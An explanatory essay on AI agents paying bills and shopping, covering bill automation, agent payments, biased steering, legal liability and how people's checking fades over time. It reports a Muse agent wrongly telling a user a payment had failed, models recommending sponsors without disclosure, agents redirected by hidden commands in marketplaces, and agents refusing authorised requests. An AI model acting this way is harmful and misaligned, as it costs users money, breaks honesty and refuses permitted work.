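Automatic bill payment prevents late fees, but it also removes a regular reminder of what things cost. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) found that households used 4.0% more electricity after they enrolled, and businesses up to 8.1% more. The study compared the change in use among customers who enrolled with the change among those who didn't. Its data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, and included more than 14 million monthly household records from 1994 to 2010.

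This method controls for lasting differences between the two groups, such as house size, but it can't fully rule out changes that coincide with enrolment. New parents, for example, might enrol because they are busy and also run the washing machine more. Results from another scheme make the attention explanation more plausible, though. Low-income customers on budget billing, which spreads the cost of peak seasons over the year, used 6.7% more electricity. A cold January didn't lead to a large bill that month, so they had less reason to turn the heating down.

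For a household with a $150 monthly bill, 4% is about $6 a month, or $72 a year. The household does get a slightly warmer or cooler home for that money. Someone who used to miss payments occasionally may also save more in late fees than they spend on the extra electricity.

Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) reports that Sexton's own remedy is to make customers open a message or click a link at least once a month before the payment goes through. An agent could easily do this by writing that April's bill is $168, up 12% on last April, and paying once its owner replies. The earlier calculation for approval requests counts only the agent's mistakes that they catch. This request is worth the interruption even though the agent has made no mistake, because it makes the person look at the price.

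### The credit card minimum

Credit cards are the clearest example of how an automatic payment can go through as planned and still serve the cardholder badly. A cardholder must pay at least a minimum each month. In the UK this is normally the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, or a fixed sum such as £5 or £25 if that is larger. Cardholders can set up automatic payments for the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance.

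*Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) used a random sample of UK cardholders from 2013 and 2014 to compare cards that switched to an automatic minimum payment with matched cards that didn't. After the switch, missed payments fell almost to zero, but the total amount repaid fell by about 40%.

Sakaguchi, Stewart and Gathergood explain how in an earlier version of the work. People who usually paid the minimum had occasionally paid a round sum such as £100 or £500, and those payments were what reduced the debt. Once they no longer had to deal with the bill each month, they made these larger payments less often. The extra interest came to two or three times the late fees they avoided. By the later version's estimate, cardholders who used the automatic minimum at some point would have paid about 20% less in interest and fees if they had never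 switched to it.

Suppose someone owes $3,000 at 22% a year and buys nothing more on the card. The monthly interest rate r is 0.22 / 12, or about 1.83%, so the first month's interest is $55. A payment of $60 reduces the debt by only $5. For a balance B and a fixed monthly payment P, the time needed to clear the debt is

months = −ln(1 − r × B / P) / ln(1 + r)

which gives about 137 months for $60 and about 25 months for $150. The table adds three other arrangements.

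| Arrangement | Months to clear the debt | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interest plus 1% of the balance, at least $25 | 179 | $4,430 |
| $60 a month | 137 | $5,210 |
| $60 a month, plus up to $500 once a year | 48 | $1,640 |
| $150 a month | 25 | $770 |
| $300 a month | 11 | $340 |

A person who pays $60 a month by hand and adds $500 each year, perhaps from a tax refund, is out of debt in four years. If they automate the $60 and forget about the $500, their bank's records would show 137 on-time payments, but they would stay in debt for more than seven years longer and pay about $3,600 more in interest.

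Warwick Business School's *Core Insights* advises automating payment of the full balance if possible, and otherwise a fixed sum well above the minimum that clears at least 10% of the debt ($300 in this example). Paying only somewhat more than the minimum may achieve little. In trials with the UK's financial regulator, researchers hid the option of an automatic minimum payment, and many people chose a fixed sum instead. *Helping people take better control of credit card debt*, from the British research funding agency UKRI, reports that those sums were often too small to keep up with the interest, and that overall debt was no lower a year later. Some of these people may not have had the money to pay more, and an agent can't change that.

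The way an agent asks about a card payment could make a large difference to how much the user repays. In an online experiment by Sakaguchi and colleagues, showing people the minimum reduced the average repayment by 16%, while prompting them to pay in full raised it by 24%. When people chose the minimum or something close to it, a further prompt led most of them to choose a higher amount. The worst question for an agent to ask is therefore "Shall I pay the $60 minimum?" It could instead keep an automatic minimum payment in case the user forgets, then show the full balance on payday before asking how much more to pay.

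### How an agent pays

A direct debit can pay only the company it was set up for, so an agent that shops needs a more general way to spend its owner's money. The simplest is a card saved either with the agent's provider or in the owner's account at a shop. This is convenient for repeat purchases, but the agent can spend up to the card's limit, and anyone who gets into the account may be able to do the same.

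A single-use card number is safer than a regular one. The card company or payment service issues it for one purchase, sometimes with a spending limit, so a thief who copies it afterwards can't use it. But it doesn't suit purchases that involve more than one charge, such as a monthly subscription or a hotel booking with a deposit now and the rest due at checkout.

Ortiz reports that ChatGPT's Wallet lets users complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, and that OpenAI opened it to US Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026. Some websites that a dot can sign in to already have the owner's card on file, so a person should check which saved cards an agent can access before giving it the login.

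Payment companies are also working on ways to prove what the user approved. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses digital records called mandates, which are signed so that later changes can be detected. A shop or bank can therefore check that a purchase matches what the user authorised. That could help to settle a dispute over whether the agent was allowed to buy something, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chose well.

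A per-purchase spending limit works best combined with a monthly limit, also enforced by the card company. With only the $50 card limit suggested earlier, an agent could still make 20 purchases of $40.

### A hotel booked twice

Axios reported the launch of Meta's Muse on 8 September 2026. Within days, a journalist at the technology publication The Information tried it on a hotel booking and described the result in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. Le Fil IA, a French news site with AI-written articles, gives the details in *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026).

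The journalist wanted two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California, and provided card details through a process involving the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. Muse then displayed an error message that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number. But it had booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

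Le Fil IA doesn't explain why Muse booked twice. One common cause of double bookings is that the hotel's system accepts the payment but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent tries again. Under skills.sh's *book hotel*, a set of instructions that developers can give an agent, the agent must not simply repeat the payment after a timeout, because the money may have moved and the room may be booked already. The instructions also set a maximum price and require the agent to stop and report the real amount if the booking would cost more.

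An approval step might not have prevented the second booking, because a person who has just read that the first payment failed has good reason to approve another attempt. A more useful safeguard is to check a source the agent doesn't write, such as the card company's app or the hotel's own list of bookings. Card alerts sent straight to the owner's phone provide this check without any effort, and would have shown within seconds that Muse's error message was wrong.

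### What agents choose from a shelf

Even when the payment goes through correctly, the agent may have bought the wrong thing. To find out how agents choose, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). It displayed eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent looked at a picture of the page and picked one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected the choice.

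The main models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no mistakes when the request named a budget, a colour or a brand. Without such instructions, they sometimes missed a clearly better deal. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%.

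A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it, and the effect differed between models. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. They became more sensitive to price when told to prioritise it, but some of the position effect remained.

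An "Overall Pick" label, which the shop awards, had an even larger effect on some models. It raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. In the researchers' statistical model of Claude's choices, the label adds 1.060 to a product's score, while the price lowers the score by 1.623 × ln(price). The label therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of e^(1.060 / 1.623), or 1.92. By this estimate, a $50 lamp could cost $96 with the label and Claude would be as likely to choose it as before.

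The researchers assigned the label at random, but in a real shop it may carry useful information. People also respond to labels and position, and the experiment had no human shoppers for comparison. It left out product pages and asked for something that would suit "a typical person". Someone who tells an agent what they need will probably get a better choice than the agents made in the experiment.

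However, sellers can adapt to agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. This made no clear difference in three-quarters of cases, but in some of the others the effect was large. For example, Gemini chose one phone cover 24 percentage points more often when only its description had changed.

### Agents buying from agents

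Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a market in which both buyers and sellers use AI agents, unlike the mock shop, where only the buyer was an AI. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a restaurant meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

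A purchase had to meet every one of the customer's requirements to count. The researchers scored it as

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if everything matches and 0 if anything is missing. They set the value at twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Suppose the usual price of a meal is $20, so that the right meal is worth $40 to the customer. Paying $18 for it gives a benefit of $22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for gives a loss of $18.

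When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this test, so it may do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. These results weaken the argument for using agents because they can search hundreds of shops.

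The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third. Taking the first acceptable offer is harmless if the others are no better, but it gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of price. A simple precaution is to tell the agent to collect three offers and show them side by side before it pays.

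Some businesses in the simulation cheated by using fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o was much easier to fool, and hidden commands often redirected all its payments to the dishonest business.

Bargaining adds another difficulty because the seller's agent negotiates for a higher price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiate over real products such as electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against all the others. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

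The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, or $26 on a $1,000 laptop. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points, or $149. A shopper who pays for a better agent may therefore save only a little more if the shop has a good one too.

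Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers' agents exceed their budgets, pay more than the retail price, or haggle without reaching a deal. Agents with larger budgets gave in sooner, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. It may help to give an agent a budget below what one is willing to pay and raise it only if the agent comes back without a deal. The only drawbacks are the extra time and, if the seller has only one item, the risk that another buyer takes it.

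All the models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer tests still show related weaknesses. Agents often accepted poor deals in Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, and even the best models failed more than half of the comparison tasks in EverydayBench. These results don't show whether the newest models still favour the top row or the first offer, but they give users good reason to look at the alternatives before an expensive purchase.

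### What to automate and what to review

Automation suits payments for which the right amount stays the same and the main danger is forgetting, such as rent, loan instalments and annual insurance premiums already agreed. A tenant learns nothing new from a monthly rent reminder and so loses little without it. The main exception is a household whose account sometimes runs low, because an automatic payment can go out two days before wages come in. An agent that checks the balance first and warns its owner would help such a household more than one that simply pays.

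Automating regular saving also works well, even if the long-run gain is smaller than early studies implied. The arrangement is worth reviewing whenever the saver changes jobs or has expensive debt. Putting $150 a month into savings makes little sense for someone paying 22% interest on a credit card, unless the money goes into a retirement plan with employer contributions.

Other payments need a person's attention because the right amount changes, or because the person may no longer want what they are paying for.

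| Task | Arrangement | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and other fixed bills | Pay automatically | When the contract changes |
| Retirement and other regular saving | Transfer automatically | Once a year and at each change of job |
| Credit card the person can clear | Pay the full balance automatically | Each statement, for unfamiliar charges |
| Credit card debt | Automate a minimum or fixed sum, then decide how much to add | Every payday |
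| Electricity, water and phone | Agent shows the amount and the change, then pays | Every bill |
| Subscriptions | Agent lists price and recent use, person decides whether to keep them | Before each renewal |
| Buying an exact product | Agent buys within a limit that the card company enforces | At the approval step |
| Buying with many options, or bargaining | Agent collects offers, person chooses | Before choosing |

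Subscriptions often charge the same amount each month, as fixed bills do, but people may stop using them without noticing. Sexton's results suggest that automatic payment makes this more likely, although he studied electricity. For less important subscriptions, such as a streaming service, an agent can ask the user a week before the renewal date and cancel if it gets no answer. That is a bad rule for home insurance or the storage that holds the family's photographs, where a missed message could do far more harm than paying for another year.

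## Whose interests the assistant serves and who pays for its mistakes

An agent follows its user's instructions, but the company that built it may earn more from some of its choices than from others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one offer at $425 and another at $450, and takes the second because its company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty.

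The company may gain much less than the user loses. If it took 3% of each sale, for example, a user who paid $450 instead of $425 would lose $25, and the company would earn another 75 cents.

### How providers earn money from agents

OpenAI includes Dots in its paid plans, so a subscriber pays the same whatever the dot buys. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report from November that OpenAI is taking no cut of Wallet purchases to start, though they could eventually bring in revenue. When Dots launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Most of those people probably wouldn't pay $20 a month, so OpenAI would need another way to fund such a product.

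Advertising could lead an assistant to serve interests other than its user's. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Google has shown ads in its AI search summaries on desktop since May 2025. Users can fairly easily ignore an ad beside an answer. Critics such as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worry more about a company training the model to bring in advertising revenue, because users would be unable to tell whether accuracy or profit came first in an answer.

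Meta plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, so it has a reason to want people to spend more and to use the shops that pay it. Meta also has a reason to keep them satisfied, since someone who returns half of what Muse buys will soon stop using it.

Amazon runs both a shop and a shopping agent. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app, and in May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon can collect data even on purchases from its competitors. It also says Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect its recommendations.

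### What models do when a sponsor pays

The company running a chatbot gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts telling models that they worked for a travel site and should favour a few sponsoring airlines. This instruction was worded as a suggestion, so a model could still put the user first. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at almost twice the price.

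Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of the cases where it suggested a sponsored flight anyway, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%.

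These results show how much a company could change a model's advice with a line or two of text, not that any travel site does so. Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download, and found the same general pattern. They also found a simple defence. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models, and from 53.0% to zero for two older OpenAI models. But the model had already been given both flights, and a table won't reveal a $425 offer that the agent left out or never looked up.

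The researchers also tested a more harmful kind of promotion, in which the sponsors were payday lenders and the user said they were in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96% of theirs.

People often fail to notice this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

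| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Accuracy in spotting promoted books (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Shown first by a chatbot, described neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 | 9.5 |

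Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The labels and warning made people better at spotting promotion, but the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The sponsored books were randomly selected, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people lost little by choosing them. A chatbot could do much more damage by using the same techniques to promote a poor insurance policy.

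### Shops that steer agents, and agents that favour their maker

A shop can influence an AI agent even if the agent's provider takes no money from sellers. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents shopping tasks that each had exactly one best product. They ran every task with and without eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees revealed late and preselected extras, while keeping the products and prices the same.

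Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the techniques and 17.3% with them. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning time, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general-retail tasks, sponsored placement alone cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. More reasoning raised its success on those tasks against all eight techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%.

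But reasoning did not protect GPT-5.6 Sol in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It found the best product in 90% of attempts with the techniques switched off, but failed all 50 times with them on, always stopping on the first page and buying something acceptable but worse. Li and colleagues then added software that made the agent write down the user's criteria before browsing and check its decision before paying, which raised its success rate from zero to 80%. Someone shopping through an agent can try something similar by giving it exact criteria and asking it to compare total prices beyond the first page.

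Evidence that agents favour their own maker's products is mixed. In October, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands for *How Language Models Learn Taste*. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that in 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and a Gemini model gave higher ratings to software or candidates linked to the identity researchers had given them.

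The software around a model can matter more than the model. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents had to add an AI service to a program. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time. It still did so in 88% of runs when the prompt described OpenAI's service as better. Without Claude Code's added instructions, the same model chose Anthropic's service in only 22% of runs, and in 16% when told OpenAI's was better. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's service almost every time but usually switched when told Anthropic's was better.

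Personal agents also come with instructions from the company that sells them, so a test of the model alone may not show how the product behaves. None of these experiments tested Dots or Muse.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, partly because clients can't easily check their work. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to place a similar duty on the companies that develop and run agents. The duty could not sensibly fall on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would require a company to:

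- disclose referral fees, revenue-sharing and other deals that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

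Disclosure alone would do little for the user who paid $450. They might learn that the agent's company had a deal with the seller, but not that the item was available for $425. The ban on harmful steering would directly address the overpayment.

Loyalty is different from the duty of care, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Booking the same hotel twice by mistake is a failure of care, while choosing a more expensive hotel to earn a commission is a failure of loyalty. A company could therefore run a perfectly loyal agent that still makes costly mistakes.

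The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports have a joint project that does research and builds prototypes of agents meant to act in the consumer's interest, according to the lab's *Loyal Agents*. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa sent people to one of the project's workshops, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, though attending doesn't commit them to anything. The GliaNet Alliance has a voluntary pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries, the legal term for those with a duty to act in another's interest.

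In April 2026, a report for the Stanford project, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the companies accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that. Greenwood proposes writing specific duties into a contract instead of waiting for courts or Congress. Some companies that sell software to law firms already accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers need to keep their clients' information confidential.

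Greenwood also tested whether a model could follow such a contract. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios, and its failures notably included refusing requests that the user had authorised. But only two scenarios tested whether payments from a seller would influence the agent, so the result is little evidence of its loyalty to the user when it has such an incentive.

Critics could object that "the user's best interests" is too vague a standard for software that even its developers don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it. This may dismiss the objection too quickly, because although it's clear whether an agent took an undisclosed commission, it often isn't clear whether it chose the best holiday for a family. A narrow duty that starts with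 the clear cases avoids much of this difficulty.

Companies also worry about being liable for every poor recommendation, and Greenwood accepts this concern as legitimate. Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit the duty to tasks the user has delegated, and start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. The proposal might still make free AI agents harder to fund. Companies could take commissions if they disclosed them, but they might earn less if they couldn't steer people towards their partners, and might then have to charge users.

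Enforcement is probably the hardest part. A user who overpays by $25 is unlikely to find out, let alone sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved and companies required to report serious incidents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The bill would also ban agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

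The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* offers lawmakers a less demanding alternative, requiring either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. Salvi's experiment gives some reason to doubt the second option, since more than half of the people who saw clear labels still chose a sponsored book.

### Competition and agents people run themselves

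Competition might make some of these rules unnecessary. Shahidi and Rusak expect firms to compete over how they design agents and make money from them, and a company that treats its users badly could lose them to a rival. This should work for faults that users notice, such as double bookings, but it works less well for steering, which users may miss. When Salvi's chatbots openly tried to persuade people, only 22% reported any bias. Independent testers could help by running shopping tests like those in *CAVEAT* on each product and publishing the results.

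People can also run an agent themselves, using free software such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. These users write the agent's instructions, so no travel site or advertiser can add a line about sponsors, and nobody takes a commission unless the users agree to it. But they still depend on a model that somebody else trained, with whatever brand preferences it picked up.

Their agent also has to deal with the same shops. Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, bought the best product in only 4.2% of Li's steered tasks, even with the added checking software. OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra reached 66.7% with the same software. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that OpenClaw's developers released it without safety or security guardrails, so its owner has to limit what it can do.

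### Amazon and Perplexity

Agents can compete only if they have access to shops. Amazon is disputing that access with Perplexity, whose Comet agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that kept the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued.

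On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the agent is a tool and that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's site. Amazon's claims against Perplexity under federal and California computer crime law were therefore unlikely to succeed.

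The court also said that the ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The underlying case has gone back to the lower court.

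Despite the ruling, Amazon can still restrict agents on its site through its terms of service, and a customer who breaks those terms might lose their account. The ruling's reasoning also may not cover every agent. A dot runs in the cloud, so a court could decide that OpenAI is the one accessing the shop.

### Who pays for a mistaken $400 purchase

Suppose someone asks an agent for a 24-inch dishwasher and it buys an 18-inch one for $400. The shop delivers what the agent ordered.

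The owner should try the shop first. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase just because it was the wrong choice, so the outcome depends on the shop's policy. If the shop charges a 15% restocking fee and $40 for collection, a mistaken $400 purchase costs the owner $100. If the agent bought the wrong non-refundable flight for the same price, the owner could lose the full $400.

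If the shop refuses, the owner can complain to the card company. US rules let people dispute credit card charges they didn't authorise and certain billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. The dishwasher doesn't fit easily into either category. *Your AI can shop for you*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, reports a warning from banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING that customers may have to pay if they authorised an AI to make purchases and it misunderstood them.

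Giving an agent access to a credit card may count as authorising its purchases, because authorisation under payment law depends more on who had permission to use the card than on whether they used it well. A charge is unauthorised only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone who borrows a credit card to make a purchase. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still treats it as a purchase the cardholder allowed.

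The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are similar. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer's loss is capped at $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it, but can be much higher if they report it later. The protection usually doesn't cover payments by someone the customer gave the card or code to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The drafters had people in mind, but if a court applied the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is just its user's tool, an assistant's purchase would be the user's own. The argument that let Perplexity's customers into Amazon could therefore count against them in a payment dispute, though that ruling concerned a different law.

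Most US states also have a law that lets a person cancel a purchase made by mistake through a seller's automated system. It applies only if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake, and the buyer must act promptly and give up the goods. An order page with a confirmation step probably counts as a chance to correct the mistake. It is also unclear whether an AI agent's mistake counts as its owner's.

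The company that provides the agent is unlikely to pay either. The four sets of consumer terms that Greenwood examined state that output may be wrong, disclaim warranties and cap liability. The company might choose to refund an unhappy customer, but the terms give the customer little basis for demanding a refund. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against mistaken AI purchases.

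| What happened | Who probably pays in the US |
|---|---|
| The agent ordered the wrong item | The owner, less whatever the shop refunds |
| The shop sent something different from the order | The shop, or the card company after a dispute |
| The shop charged twice for one order | The shop, or the card company after a dispute |
| The agent placed the same order twice | Probably the owner, unless the shop cancels one |
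| A thief stole the card number and used it | Mostly the card company, if the owner reports it in time |
| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into buying | Unclear |

In the last case, the owner never wanted the purchase but had given the agent permission to pay. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for agents' mistakes as "murky". ChatGPT Wallet uses a separate payment token for each transaction, like a single-use card number, but this doesn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong dishwasher.

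Buyers in the UK and EU can undo a purchase more easily. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel stays on fixed dates or made-to-order goods. Banks there must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but the same question arises about permission given to an agent. In the UK, a credit card company also shares responsibility when a seller breaks the contract on an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. That wouldn't help with the dishwasher, since the seller kept to the contract.

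US authorities have not settled who should pay. Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August that it was still unclear how the FTC would respond to agents. In February the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body, launched an initiative on agents. Its first paper is about how existing methods for proving identity and permission could apply to them. Better records of what the owner authorised would make disputes easier to decide, but somebody would still have to bear the loss.

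Until the rules are clearer, users can limit their losses by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. Kiplinger recommends this, along with payment alerts. If something goes wrong, it advises contacting the bank quickly, disputing the charge in writing, revoking the agent's access and taking screenshots of the transactions.

### The cost of leaving

Someone who no longer trusts an agent has to revoke its access and set up a replacement. How easily they can revoke access depends on how they granted it. If they connected an account through the service's own sign-in page, the agent usually received a limited permission that they can cancel in the account's settings. If they gave the agent a password, they need to change it. Cancelling the agent's subscription does not necessarily end its access.

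An agent often signs in with its owner's details, so a bank can't tell agent from owner. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to use short-lived credentials that cover a single task and can be cancelled immediately. The bank could then see that it was dealing with an agent and check what the owner had allowed. Warner's draft bill would have the standards institute develop such credentials but wouldn't require companies to use them.

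Someone has to take over the old agent's standing instructions before the account closes. If the agent was due to cancel a streaming service in March, the subscription will renew unless the owner or a new agent cancels it. The owner can ask the old agent to list its instructions and everything it has stored about them, then give that list to the new one. The old agent may leave things out, so the owner may want to check the list against the product's settings. EU and UK data protection law gives people a right to a portable copy of data they have provided, but that right generally doesn't cover conclusions a company has drawn from the data, such as a guess that someone prefers aisle seats.

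Suppose a person has 12 connected accounts and 10 standing instructions, and each takes five minutes to move to a new agent. That comes to 110 minutes, or about $37 if they value their time at $20 an hour. If the old agent was overpaying by $25 on each purchase, moving would pay for itself by the second one, but the person probably wouldn't know about the overpayments.

An agent is easier to leave if the user keeps the important information outside it from the start. Greenwood's framework puts the user's spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and preferences in a separate file that the agent has to follow. A household can keep a similar plain document that also includes its standing instructions, and give it to the next agent it uses.

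## How people check an assistant's work, and when they stop

When an agent buys the wrong dishwasher, its owner usually bears the loss, so it matters whether the owner notices the mistake in time. Many people check carefully at first and less as the weeks go by. Some of that is sensible, because nobody needs to read every line an accurate agent writes. People over-rely on an agent when they accept its output or actions more often than its accuracy justifies.

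### Why checking fades as agents improve

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before personal AI agents existed. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves its operator two kinds of work, monitoring the system and taking over from it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that several studies found people can't sustain effective attention for hours when watching for rare, unpredictable failures.

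Researchers call this lapse automation complacency. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds three common elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and misses failures as a result. Both experts and novices do this, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one study the paper cites, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

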